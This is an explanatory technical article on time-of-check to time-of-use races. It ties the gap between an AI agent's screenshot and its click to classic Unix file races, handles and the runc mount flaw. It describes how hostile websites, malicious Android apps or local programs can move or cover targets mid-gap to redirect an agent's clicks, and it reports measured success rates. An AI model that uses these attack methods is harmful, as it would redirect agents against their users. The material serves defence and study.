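# Binding an agent's click to a verified screen state: re-checking, handles and atomic check-and-use

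## How a computer-use agent clicks, and where the race arises

A computer-use agent is a program that carries out tasks through the same graphical interface that people use. An AI model receives an image of the screen, chooses the next action, and issues mouse clicks and keystrokes. Such agents fill in forms, shop, move files and change settings in a web browser, on a desktop or on a phone. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) lists four recent models whose developers report success rates of 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks with a human reference score of 72.4%. However, several seconds usually pass between the image and the click, and if the screen changes in that time, the click can land on something the model didn't choose.

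Security researchers call this kind of fault a TOCTOU race, short for time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In the classic cases, a program checks that a file is safe to open, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. Researchers have developed remedies for these file races, but whether those remedies also work for clicks depends on where the race occurs in the agent's loop.

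### The loop and its two kinds of click

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) breaks the agent's loop into five steps. The agent captures the screen or the page, combines the capture with the task and its own history, reasons about the next move, issues a command, and observes the effect, which starts the next round. The minimal agent that Aggarwal and colleagues publish as a template does all this in about twenty lines of code. It requests a screenshot, passes it to the model, waits for a list of actions without checking the screen again, executes them in order, and repeats.

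That list often holds more than one action. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 19.1 actions per OSWorld task in 5.86 batches, or about three actions per screenshot. By the third click of a batch, the screenshot is older than it was at the first click, and the model has had to guess how the first two would change the screen.

Each click needs an address, and there are two common ways to give one. A coordinate click names a position, say 640 pixels across and 400 down, and whatever is there on arrival receives it. The browser or window system settles who that is, in a step called the hit test. An element-bound action names a particular part of the interface instead. On a web page that might be a link in the DOM, the browser's internal tree of page elements; on Android it might be a button with its own resource identifier. (Some agents also act by running scripts, as Jiang,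 Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, note.)

Agents often click by screen position because it works in any application. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that element identifiers are often missing or inconsistent in complex apps, so a general-purpose agent relies on position instead. But a click by position carries no record of the intended target. Android delivers it to whichever component occupies the coordinates, even if that component belongs to a different app from the one in the screenshot. How an agent clicks is a separate choice from what it reads. The browser tool Midscene, for example, reads the structure of the page but still clicks by position. Jiang and colleagues found that whether a moved or covered button misleads an agent depends largely on how the agent clicks.

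In this TOCTOU race, the check is the observation. The model may reason about it for ten seconds, but its conclusions still apply to the moment of capture. The use is the moment when the click takes effect. This is slightly after dispatch, when the click is handed to the browser or operating system, because the hit test still has to happen. The window is the time between check and use. Nearly all of it is what researchers call the observation-to-action gap, the time from the capture of the screen to the delivery of the action.

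### When a change becomes a race

Most changes on a screen do no harm. A clock ticks, an animation plays in a corner, and the click lands where it should. Jiang and colleagues give a condition that separates these from the changes that matter. Write s_c for the state of the page at check time, s_u for its state at use time, and a for the action. Bind(a, s) stands for the concrete element or value that the action refers to in state s. A TOCTOU vulnerability occurs when

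s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The agent issues the same action in both cases, but the action reaches a different target or value. If Bind depends only on the action and the state, the second half of the condition is enough by itself, because two different bindings imply two different states. The first half only gives the cause.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example from the Forbes homepage that involves no attacker. After the page finishes its initial rendering, the agent picks a spot in the area that the user wants to click, for instance to continue reading. At this point, Bind(a, s_c) is the link to the article. Before the agent clicks, an advertisement loads, as happens on many news sites, and its overlay covers part of that area. If the chosen spot lies under the overlay, Bind(a, s_u) is the advertisement, and the click opens the advertiser's page. If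 the spot is still uncovered, the page state has changed just as much but the binding has not, and the click opens the article. The example shows that ordinary pages can produce the race, but not how often they do, since Forbes was not among the five live websites on which the team tested agents.

The words "or value" in the definition of Bind allow it to cover a price change. One of the team's test pages offers a plane ticket at $500, and the user has told the agent to buy at $600 or less. While the model is processing the page, the price rises to $700. The purchase button is the same element in the same place, so this meets the condition for a TOCTOU failure only if the price counts as part of what the click refers to. A one-time password that expires before the agent submits it is harder to fit to the definition, because the button and the code are unchanged and the only difference is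 that the server no longer accepts the code. Jiang and colleagues still count this as a TOCTOU failure, which requires a loose reading of their formula.

Other definitions include different cases. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, requires that the click position lie inside the intended element when the screen is captured and inside a different, attacker-controlled element when the click arrives. Read strictly, that excludes both the Forbes advertisement and the ticket price. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, use a broader definition, in which an action is stale if it was valid on the screen the model saw but is no longer valid on the screen at dispatch. This easily covers the expired password, but it requires some way to judge what counts as "valid".

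### How long the gap lasts

Xu measured the gap on ten OSWorld tasks, including file management, terminal commands and browsing. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled an Ubuntu virtual machine, and the program logged when it captured the screenshot and when it dispatched the input. The mean gap was 6.51 seconds, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the gap varies with the task. In 45 later runs on a simple checkout page the mean was 4.06 seconds, while in one run with another model, Qwen3.6-plus, the gap was 35.2 seconds.

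Qian and colleagues timed five Android phone agents on three tasks each, ten times per task. The averages for each agent and task ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM, which uses its own 9-billion-parameter model, to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3. The agents that let the user choose a model ran on qwen3-vl-plus. Individual steps must have fallen outside that range, since it covers only averages.

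Newer models have superseded both Claude Opus 4.6 and qwen3-vl-plus, but the gap has not clearly shrunk. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low effort spent 75.7 seconds per OSWorld task on model calls and its own processing, or about 13 seconds per batch over 5.86 batches. This figure is calculated, not measured, and it slightly overstates the gap because the total includes whatever the agent did after its last action. For Claude Opus 5 at low effort, a later model in the line that Xu used, the figure is about 6 seconds per batch, based on the whole task time, including the time the desktop took to respond.

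Smaller models can be quicker. *UI-Mate* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model tuned for low latency took a median of 3.03 seconds for a full step, including 2.11 seconds in the model call. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites a benchmark on live phones in which agents using models of around 8 billion parameters averaged 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step. A step includes the wait for the screen to settle after the action, so the gap is shorter than these figures.

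Returning screenshots faster does little to shorten the gap between screenshot and click. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version of their test system that returned a new screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action, where standard systems take two to three seconds. The time spent waiting on the desktop fell almost to zero, but the model's time per task rose from 75.7 to 93.9 seconds, partly because the agent now received screenshots before the application had reacted and had to request new ones. The gap is the time the model spends thinking, so it will remain as long as agents think for seconds before they click.

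### What can change the screen in the meantime

A longer gap leaves more time for a change, but who makes the change matters at least as much, because different sources can alter different things.

Ordinary activity is the most widespread cause of screen changes before a click. Advertisements load late, carousels turn, prices refresh, and a colleague edits the same spreadsheet. The change can also come from outside the application. Qian and colleagues show an agent that means to send a message but answers an incoming phone call instead. These events aren't aimed at the agent or timed to its click, so they cause harm only by chance.

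Su and colleagues measured how often the screen changes by chance before an agent acts. They recorded the screen ten times a second while two agents, running on MiMo-V2.6-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, worked through 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks. The screen changed noticeably between the last screenshot and the dispatch of the action on about 17% of steps, but the area around the target changed for only 1.2% of targeted actions with one model and 1.1% with the other. OSWorld is fairly static, though. On 49 web tasks with live dashboards, carousels and games, the target area changed for 15.9% of targeted actions when the team switched off the last check in their monitoring tool. The tool still restarted the model whenever a dialog or a new page appeared, so the rate would probably be higher with no monitoring at all.

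These are counts of changed pixels, which are only a proxy for Bind. A button changing colour raises the count even though the click would still be right, and the count doesn't include invisible changes that may make the click go wrong.

A hostile website has a narrower reach but can choose what to change and when. In the threat model of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker controls one web origin, meaning one site as the browser separates it from others. The attacker decides everything there, including the page's elements and layout, its scripts and timers, and the server's replies. The site can therefore move or cover a button, change a price, or let a code expire, and it can schedule the change for when an agent is likely to be working out its next action. The attacker can estimate how long agents take but cannot see when a particular one will finish. It also does not control the browser,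 the operating system or the agent, and cannot put another application's window under the click.

Software on the same device can do this. Xu assumes a program that runs with the user's ordinary privileges, such as a malicious application or browser extension. The program can raise windows and notifications over whatever the agent is viewing, and it can change a web page's contents from within the browser, sometimes without changing any pixels. It cannot modify the agent's code or instructions, or its connection to the model. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and no defence in place, the window-swapping form of the attack redirected all 45 clicks in the test.

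Qian and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, an Android app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. It can control its own window and bring another app to the front, as any Android app can, but it cannot change what that other app contains. Even so, redirecting a single action worked in every trial on all six agents they tested. This attack arguably makes a stronger case than one by a program that already runs freely in a desktop session, because that program could do much of the damage without the agent's help. Android's sandbox would stop the app from sending a text message or installing software itself, but the app can get around the sandbox by misdirecting the agent's tap.

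The differences in reach also determine which changes a defence can detect. A monitor inside the web page can't detect a window that appears on top of the browser, and comparing screenshots misses changes that don't alter any pixels.

### Why this is not prompt injection

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a TOCTOU attack because both make an agent do what an attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker places text or images where the agent will read them, and the model treats them as instructions. Jones and colleagues list prompt injection separately from TOCTOU mismatches, which they group with other forms of interface deception.

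A pure race does harm only because of the delay between the screenshot and the click. Without that delay, it would do none, because the model has read the screen correctly and chosen the right target. An injected instruction, or a fake button already on the screen, would still do the same harm. Xu similarly writes that injection deceives the model before or during the observation, while in a race the model reasons correctly about a screen that has since changed.

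Better judgement by the model therefore does little to help. A filter that searches the screen for malicious text may find none, because the screen the model saw can be harmless. When Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to an agent's standing instructions, the agent failed as often as before.

An attacker can still combine the two kinds of trick. After a redirected tap, many apps ask for confirmation, so the agent looks again and sees an unexpected screen. When Qian and colleagues tested this with a file-deletion prompt, agents confirmed the deletion in only 1 of 60 trials. They confirmed it in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first displayed an innocent-sounding reason for deleting files. The agents were misled by that earlier text, even though they were looking at the real screen when they confirmed.

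## Why checking a file twice does not close the race

The best-studied file race involves access() and open(), two Unix system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use both calls together when they have more rights than the person running them. Unix lets a program's owner mark it "setuid", so that it runs with the owner's rights no matter who starts it. Many setuid programs belong to root, the account that can read and change everything.

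Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, give the example of a printing program. It needs root's rights to place files in the print queue, but the same rights let it read every file on the machine, and it should print only what the user could have read anyway. So before opening a file, the program calls access(), which tests the rights of the person who started the program instead of the program's own. The race then runs as follows:

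1. The program calls access() on a path name, say /tmp/X. The kernel looks up the name, finds the user's own file and reports that the user may read it.
2. The user, who is the attacker here, makes /tmp/X refer to a protected file.
3. The program calls open() on /tmp/X. The kernel looks up the name again, finds the protected file and opens it, since the program has root's rights.

Both calls work correctly. The answer from access() is correct for the file that /tmp/X referred to during the check, and open() opens whatever file /tmp/X refers to when open() runs. The race has existed since access() was introduced in 1979, and FreeBSD's manual says that programmers should never use the call.

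### Why the name is at fault

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, call this a binding flaw because the program assumes that a name stays bound to one object. Unix programs can refer to a file by path name or by file descriptor. A path name is a route through the directories that the kernel follows afresh at every call, so it can lead to a different file each time. A file descriptor is a number that the kernel gives a program when the program opens a file. It refers to that file, and no other process can redirect it.

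Because of this difference, two calls on the same path name can race, as with access() followed by open(), but two calls on the same descriptor cannot. An open() followed by a call on the descriptor it returned cannot race either.

A long path gives an attacker more places to interfere. Bishop and Dilger write w(I, o) for the statement that some untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside directories d₁ to dₙ, they prove that

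w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One directory that the attacker can alter is enough, wherever it sits in the path. If the attacker can alter none of them, the same two calls are harmless. An exploitable flaw therefore needs both a gap between the calls and someone untrusted who can change the name's meaning during the gap. A second check removes neither.

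A coordinate click is like a path name because the hit test looks up what is at the position only when the click arrives. Bishop and Dilger also mention the case where a name still refers to the same file but the file has changed, which matters if the program is going to read its contents. A ticket whose price rises while the purchase button stays the same is closer to that case.

### What the existing calls allow

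Opening the file first and calling access() afterwards does not close the race, because the attacker may have switched the link back by the time of the check, as a 1994 post to the Bugtraq mailing list explained. Checking both before and after the open fails too, because the attacker can switch the link after the first check and switch it back before the second.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, the paper whose main title Borisov and colleagues borrowed for their reply, proved that no arrangement of such checks works. Their theorem has three assumptions:

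- The program can find out whether the user may have the file only through the file's path name.
- No call that checks permission also returns a descriptor, or any other fixed identifier, for the file it checked.
- The attacker can win every race.

The proof treats the program as a sequence of calls that either check permission or do something else, such as opening the file. The attacker swaps in a file that the user may read just before each check, then swaps in the protected file just after it. Every check is therefore made on the permitted file, while every other call acts on the same protected file, so the program finds no inconsistency however often it compares its results. Dean and Hu note that the argument also covers other TOCTOU races where a program has no single operation that both checks and acquires a resource.

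This impossibility result assumes a fixed set of system calls, so a new kernel call could make it no longer apply. A program can also give up its extra rights before opening the file, but Dean and Hu set that option aside because it works differently across Unix systems. They instead assumed a weaker attacker, who can perhaps win some races but not a long series of them.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

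In Dean and Hu's scheme, the program calls access() and open(), then repeats the pair k more times. After each repeat, it compares the kernel's internal identifier for the newly opened file with that of the file it opened before. If access() ever refuses, or the identifiers differ, the program gives up.

With one extra round, the attacker needs the permitted file in place for the first access(), the protected file for the first open(), the permitted file again for the second access(), and the same protected file for the second open(). The attacker must switch the files three times, each time between two particular calls. With k extra rounds, the attacker has to win 2k + 1 races.

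Suppose the attacker wins each race with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of winning all 2k + 1 races is then p²ᵏ⁺¹. An attacker who wins half the time wins three races in a row in one attempt out of 8, and fifteen in a row in one out of 32,768. As k increases, the program's work grows linearly and the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially.

To find realistic values of p, Dean and Hu attacked the plain access/open pair, with no extra rounds, on four systems.

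| System | Processors | Attempts | Successes | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.4.18 | 1 | 1,500,000 | 1 | 0.00000067 |
| FreeBSD 4.7 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.000014 |
| SunOS 4.1.4 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,316 | 0.0013 |
| Solaris 8 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 117,573 | 0.12 |

These counts confirm the range of success rates that *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) gives for the experiment, from about 6.7 in 10 million to 12 in 100. The lowest rate rests on a single success, so the true rate on that machine could easily be several times higher. The highest comes from the only machine with two processors, where the attacker's program could run at the same time as its victim. On a single processor, the attacker can act only when the kernel interrupts the victim, and the kernel usually lets a program run for tens of milliseconds at a time. All four rates also come from one attack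 program, which Dean and Hu had tuned by hand, so they reflect that program as much as the systems it attacked.

Dean and Hu suggested k = 7, or fifteen races, and expected the chance of a successful attack to fall below 10⁻¹⁵. Their Solaris figure gives a chance of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is higher but still tiny. At ten hours per million attempts, faster than any run they timed, the attacker could expect to wait about 100,000 years to succeed.

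They also tested the multiplication itself by adding short pauses to the victim that made every race easy to win. With pauses of random length, the attack on Linux succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000 with no extra round, 43,479 times with one, 16,479 with two and 550 with five. Each round cut the rate by more than half, roughly as the formula predicts. With fixed pauses, however, the attacker could match the timing instead of guessing it, and the success rate stayed near 100% even for moderately large k. Dean and Hu saw this danger and recommended random delays before every call.

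When the victim had no added pauses, they never saw an attack get past even one extra round. But they also reported that they could not tune the attacker properly for that case, so the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence.

The scheme must repeat open() as well as access(). If a program checked ten times and then opened the file once, the attacker could leave the permitted file in place during the checks and would need to win only the race after the last one. Repeating open() does no harm with an ordinary file, but Dean and Hu warn against the scheme where the use has side effects, as when opening a tape drive rewinds the tape. A click that buys something clearly has side effects too. An agent that looks at the screen again before clicking may shorten the remaining window, but it does not increase the number of races an attacker has to win.

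### When the attacker sets the pace

A year later, Borisov and colleagues defeated the scheme by slowing the victim and observing its timing. The attacker supplies the path name, and they found names that took so long to look up that the kernel had to fetch data from disk, which suspended the victim mid-call. Operating system records that ordinary users could read revealed when each call had begun. The attacker could wait for a call to start, make the switch while the victim was suspended, and wait for the next call. Random delays between calls made little difference because the attacker reacted to each call and did not need to predict it.

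At the recommended setting of k = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. These results are the source of the "above 90%" rate that Naeem and Henry compare with the earlier range of 6.7 in 10 million to 0.12. That range is the probability of winning a single race, whereas this attack had to win fifteen in a row to succeed. If the races are equally hard and independent, the FreeBSD result corresponds to a probability p of about 0.994 of winning each one.

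More rounds helped only a little. With k = 100 (201 races), the attack still succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. Even on Linux, the protection is poor, because at that rate an attacker who can try ten times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A version of the attack adapted to very long series of rounds succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux at k = 1,000.

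Borisov and colleagues then built and attacked a stronger defence, in which the program chose at random whether to call access() or open() next, so a fixed pattern of switches would fail. But the attacker could tell which call the program was making and put the matching file in place. At k = 100, the attack succeeded in between 19 and 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system. The team did not test all of the hardening that Dean and Hu had suggested, such as giving the victim higher processor priority, but they doubted that it would help.

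Extra rounds also take time. On Linux, checking and opening a file took 393 microseconds with k = 100, compared with 3 microseconds for a plain access() and open() pair. Starting a helper process with only the user's rights and letting it open the file took 135 microseconds, and that method doesn't need access().

Alan Hu conceded on his publication list that the attack had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. He added that the theory was still valid but had assumed that the attacker had a real chance of losing each race. That is a fair account of the formula, because if p is close to 1, so is pⁿ for any practical n.

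The assumption that the races are independent is also weaker than it looks, because whatever helps an attacker win one race tends to help with all of them. Suppose that in 1 attempt out of 100 the attacker keeps in step with the victim and wins every race, and that in the other 99 the attacker wins each race with probability 0.1. Across all attempts, the chance of winning any single race is 0.109. If the races were independent, the chance of winning all fifteen would be 0.109¹⁵, or about 4 in 10¹⁵. The real chance is about 1 in 100, and adding rounds cannot bring it below that. A measured average for one race therefore shows how safe a series of races is only if the attacker is known to have no way to win them together.

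### Taking the timing back from the attacker

In 2008, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, tried to rescue the approach. One of them, David Wagner, had helped to write the attack. They observed that Dean and Hu's program looked up the entire path in every round, so a path that was slow to look up stretched every gap. Their replacement goes through the path one component at a time and finishes the repeated checks on each component before moving to the next. For a path with the components f₁, f₂ and f₃ and two rounds of checks, the order changes from

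f₁, f₂, f₃, f₁, f₂, f₃ to f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂, f₃, f₃.

The time between two checks of f₁ no longer depends on the length of the rest of the path, so the attacker can no longer extend that time by making the path longer.

Tsafrir and colleagues then tested the core of the method against an attacker with an unrealistic advantage. The defending program announced each step in shared memory just before taking it, so the attacker always knew where it was. On five machines with several processors, they measured p, the chance of winning one round, and t, the time a round took. From these they estimated the expected time until an attacker won k rounds in a row as

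Bₖ = t · p⁻ᵏ.

The highest measured p on local disks was nearly 6%. Slowing the defender raised p but also made every attempt longer. On the most vulnerable machine, an attacker would need a little over a month on average to win seven times in a row, more than 2.5 years to win eight, and about 53 years to win nine.

This is much better evidence than a failed attack by an attacker who has to guess the timing, because it assumes the attacker knows the timing perfectly. The safety margin still varied greatly with the equipment. When the files were on a network drive, the expected time for nine wins on one Linux machine fell from around 10¹¹ years to 0.8 years. Tsafrir and colleagues concluded that the choice of k did not change dramatically. A few more rounds would indeed make up the difference, but a programmer would have to know to add them.

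They also stated that the experiment proved nothing in general. Their argument depended on the assumption that attackers could not "systematically and consistently slow down the defender" once it handled one component at a time. The test covered the known ways of slowing a program but could not rule out undiscovered ones.

In *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009), Cai, Gui and Johnson defeated a scheme from the previous year that split the path into short pieces. They overloaded the table in which the kernel keeps recently used file names, so that looking up even a single component could use up the victim's entire turn on the processor. The kernel then suspended the victim and let the attacker run before the victim's next call. The scheme failed because the attacker could still influence how long each piece took.

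Attackers can exploit even very short windows. Naeem and Henry attacked a flaw in runc, a program that starts software containers, and succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs, although the typical window was at most 28 microseconds. They also found that published fixes for races in two other programs, the clock-setting tool chrony and the package manager rpm, were incomplete because the repaired programs still looked up some paths by name, and a variant of the attack worked at those paths.

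Repeating the check makes a failure less likely, but how much less depends on who controls the timing. If the file changes at times unrelated to the program's own steps, each additional race multiplies the odds against a failure. If an attacker can slow the program down or follow its progress, p, the chance that the attacker wins a single race, can approach 1, and neither Dean and Hu's formula nor their measurements limit how close it can get.

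## Handles: fixing which object an operation will reach

Repeated checks depend on timing because the kernel looks up the name again at every call. A handle makes the later lookups unnecessary because it keeps referring to one particular object even when names or positions change. In handle binding, a program checks an object and then acts on it through the same handle, so nobody can substitute another object, however long the program pauses between the two steps. For files, the handle is the file descriptor that open() returns.

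### Open first, then check

A program that checks a path and then opens it has the two steps in the wrong order. The safe order is:

1. Call open() on the path name. The kernel looks up the name once and returns a descriptor.
2. Call fstat() on the descriptor. This reports the type, owner, permissions and size of the opened file, along with its device and inode numbers, which together identify it.
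3. If the report is acceptable, read or write through the same descriptor. If not, close it.

An attacker can still swap the file before step 1, and the program will then open the wrong one. But fstat() examines the file the program opened, so the check can reject the substitute. A swap after step 1 changes only what the name refers to, and the program no longer uses the name. The descriptor still leads to the original file even if someone renames it, puts another in its place or deletes its last name, because Unix keeps the file until the last program using it closes it.

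Dean and Hu's impossibility proof doesn't cover this order, because it assumes that the path name is a program's only way to learn whether the user may access a file. Through the descriptor, fstat() can check some conditions on the file itself, such as whether it is a regular file owned by a certain user.

This check does not fully replace access(), because a user's right to a file also depends on permission to pass through every directory above it, which fstat() does not report. A file that everyone may read, in a directory that only its owner may enter, would pass the check even though other users could not open it. It is therefore still better for the printing program to let a process with only the user's rights open the file.

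The first step also has to be harmless, because it comes before the check. If a program calls open() with the option to empty the file, the contents are gone by the time fstat() shows that the file has the wrong owner.

### Directories and processes

A descriptor can also refer to a directory. The call openat() takes such a descriptor and a relative path, and the kernel looks up the path starting from that directory. In *open.2*, a page of the Linux manual, Kerrisk describes the descriptor as a reference that stays stable even if someone renames the directory.

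Once a program has opened and checked the last directory in a path, dₙ, it can open the file f relative to that directory's descriptor. This removes the terms for d₁ to dₙ from Bishop and Dilger's formula and leaves only w(I, f), the risk that someone changes what the file's own name refers to. If the relative path contains further directories, the kernel still looks those up by name, so a careful program opens and checks each in turn or uses openat2(), a newer call that can restrict the whole lookup.

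Deleting a file is an exception, because it removes a name from a directory. A program can bind the directory where the deletion happens, but Unix has no ordinary call that deletes the file behind a given descriptor.

Linux process IDs (PIDs) have a similar problem. To stop another process, a program traditionally sends a signal to that process's PID. Corbet (2019) explains in *Rethinking race-free process signaling* that most Linux systems at the time assigned PIDs only up to 32,768 before reusing free ones. If the target had ended and a new process had taken its PID, the signal would reach the new process. One of the flaws that Naeem and Henry tested, in the crash reporter apport, relied on an attacker reusing the PID of a crashed program.

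The remedy is a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to a process. Corbet notes that a signal sent through it can never reach a different process. If the original process has ended, trying to send the signal returns an error.

Getting the pidfd can involve a race, because pidfd_open() takes a process ID, and Linux may have reassigned it to another process before the call. A parent usually avoids this with its children, since Linux doesn't reuse a child's ID until something has collected the child's exit status. Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)* lists the exceptions, such as another thread collecting the status first, and recommends that in those cases the parent get the pidfd from the same call that creates the child.

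For a process that already exists, it again helps to open a handle before checking, as with files. The killall command stops every process with a given name. A message on LKML, the Linux kernel mailing list, sketches a version that first opens a handle to each process. If the program then reads the process's name and sends the signal through that handle, it doesn't matter if the process number was reassigned earlier, because the program has checked the same process it is about to stop.

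### A mount by name: the runc case

Container software shows what happens when a program checks a path carefully and then acts by name. A container is an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. When runc sets up a container, it mounts directory trees, attaching each one at a chosen place in another tree.

Before mounting, runc resolved the path of the destination directory to check that it was inside the container. It then passed the path to the kernel, which looked it up again. *CVE-2021-30465*, the official advisory (Sarai, 2021), describes the resulting flaw in versions up to 1.0.0-rc94. Between the two lookups, another container that shared the storage could replace the directory with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, and the mount would land outside the container. With certain configurations, the attacker could get the host's file system mounted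 inside a container.

In Naeem and Henry's 2,000 ordinary runs, one container was starting up while one program swapped the directory. Besides the 603 runs in which the attack succeeded and exposed files from the host, there were two kinds of failure:

- In 685, runc's path check hit an error and runc refused to mount.
- In 712, the attack lost the race. In 315 of these, runc's final check had not examined the intended directory in the first place.

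That leaves 1,000 runs in which the final check examined the right directory, and the attack succeeded in about 60% of them. The 28-microsecond window is the median time in those runs from the end of the check until just after the kernel had looked up the path, and 90% of the times fell between 14.4 and 53.4 microseconds. The true window is slightly shorter, since it closes when the lookup happens. An attacker can hit it without precise timing by using a program that keeps swapping the directory for as long as runc is running.

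The success rate ranged from 8% to 94% across Naeem and Henry's setups, depending on the machine and the attack, but the highest figures count a launch of many containers as a success if any one escaped. The person who discovered the flaw first tried a smaller setup, which always failed.

### The repair

Sarai and Meyerhans (2021), in *rootfs*, the patch for this flaw, made runc do the following:

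1. Resolve the path inside the container and open the result, which yields a descriptor for the directory.
2. Ask the kernel for the path of the directory that it has just opened. If this is not the expected path, refuse to continue.
3. Mount through the descriptor.

The mount() call accepts only path names, so the third step needs a workaround. Linux gives each of a program's open descriptors a path, /proc/self/fd/ followed by the descriptor's number. When runc passes this path to mount(), the kernel goes straight to the open directory and doesn't look up the container's own path again.

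An attacker can still move the directory after the second step. Sarai and Meyerhans accepted this because a directory that was inside the container when checked should be safe to mount on. Once runc has mounted something on the directory, its old descriptor is no longer suitable for changing the new mount's settings, so runc reopens the path and checks it again.

Naeem and Henry tried a stronger attack on both versions, swapping the parent of the checked directory. The old version mounted in the wrong place in all 20 runs. The repaired version mounted on the checked directory in all 20 of its runs, even though the path no longer led there.

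### Testing a fix without having to win the race

It is hard to tell from ordinary runs whether a fix works, because a failed attack may mean only that the attacker was too slow. Naeem and Henry built a test system, Chronos, that removes the element of luck. For runc, a test goes through four steps:

1. Chronos lets the program perform its check, then pauses it as it enters the system call that uses the path, before the kernel has looked up the name.
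2. A separate process, with only the permissions a real attacker would have, makes the swap.
3. Once the swap is complete, Chronos releases the call.
4. Chronos records which object the call acted on, the original or the substitute.

With this hold in place, the swap redirected the mount in all 100 runs of the vulnerable version of runc. In all 50 runs of the repaired version, the mount reached the original directory. A real attacker can't pause the victim like this, so the result shows that the flaw exists but not how easily someone could exploit it. Chronos also needs the race specified in advance, and its result covers only that race.

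Chronos is valuable mainly because it requires evidence before it classifies a version as fixed, for example that the mount landed on the original directory although the swap had taken place. Without such evidence, the result is "indeterminate". For comparison, Naeem and Henry used two simpler checkers that only looked for the attack's effect. Both classified the vulnerable runc as fixed in 800 trials in which the swap had not happened in time to matter.

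Refusals are also poor evidence. The vulnerable version of runc refused to mount in 685 of the 2,000 ordinary runs, so a tester who saw only those runs might have concluded it had a working defence.

### Fixes that missed a path

Naeem and Henry then read published fixes, looked for places where the repaired program still used a name, and moved the attack there. All 22 fixes that they tested against the original attack stopped it. They also tested 14 of these against the moved attack, and 12 stopped it. The fixes for rpm and chrony did not.

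The package manager rpm sets the permissions of the files it installs, usually with root's rights. The original flaw let an account that owned the installation directory make rpm change the permissions of another file. Version 4.18.0 introduced a repair based on descriptors. But when an upgrade leaves a file's contents unchanged, rpm runs separate code, which still changed permissions by name. In the held test, a file that only its owner could read became readable and writable by everyone. Version 4.18.1 uses the descriptor in that code too.

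The public records did not yet reflect the remaining flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database described the problem as fixed in 4.18.0, and Debian's security tracker listed the Debian 12 package as fixed, although that package contained the incomplete repair. Debian amended the entry in November 2026.

The fault in chrony involved a socket, an endpoint through which programs exchange messages. When root runs chrony's command-line client, the client changes its socket's permissions by name. Version 4.8 hid the socket to make the race harder to exploit, but an attacker could still redirect the change to another file. This danger is narrower than the one in runc because the attacker must already be able to run code as chrony's service account, and common confinement systems can block the attack.

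| Version | Redirected in held tests | Redirected in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| runc 1.0.0-rc94 | 100 of 100 | 603 of 2,000 |
| runc 1.0.0-rc95 (repaired) | 0 of 50 | – |
| rpm 4.18.0 (incomplete repair) | 10 of 10 | 17 of 100 |
| rpm 4.18.1 (repaired) | 0 of 10 | – |
| chrony 4.9 (incomplete repair) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1,200 |
| chrony 4.9 with the proposed repair | 0 of 10 | – |

The chrony figures show how easily ordinary testing can miss such a flaw. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,200, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 92% chance of seeing none succeed. The 1 in 1,200 figure is only a rough estimate because it is based on a single success.

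Both repairs were sound where they applied, but they failed because an attacker needs only one remaining operation that refers to a file by name, and a large program may contain many. In the talk *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, Sarai (2026), who wrote runc's repair, lists 14 vulnerabilities of this general kind in container software, with identifiers from 2017 to 2025, and warns that "every pathname syscall is potentially dangerous". By then runc used descriptors for most of the work of creating mount points, but its mounting code had not yet moved to newer Linux calls that accept descriptors directly. Sarai regretted not making that change much earlier.

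### Identity, contents and choice

A handle fixes which object an operation will reach, but the object's contents and attributes can still change. While one program holds a descriptor, another can write to the same file, and the file's owner can change its permissions. The result of fstat() describes the file at the moment of the call, and parts of it may be out of date a microsecond later.

In one of Naeem and Henry's cases in the web server Apache, a handle would not have prevented the race, because the text in memory changed while its address stayed the same. Apache's status page measured the length of a text in shared memory and then copied it. Between those steps, another part of the server could replace the text with a longer one. When Chronos paused the program between the two steps, version 2.4.9 wrote one byte beyond the end of its buffer. Version 2.4.10 first makes a private copy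 of the text and works only from that.

A private copy solves the problem if the program needs only the copied data. It wouldn't help the agent that agreed to buy a ticket at $500, because the website charges the price that applies when the purchase goes through. A handle to the purchase button wouldn't help either, since only the price has changed.

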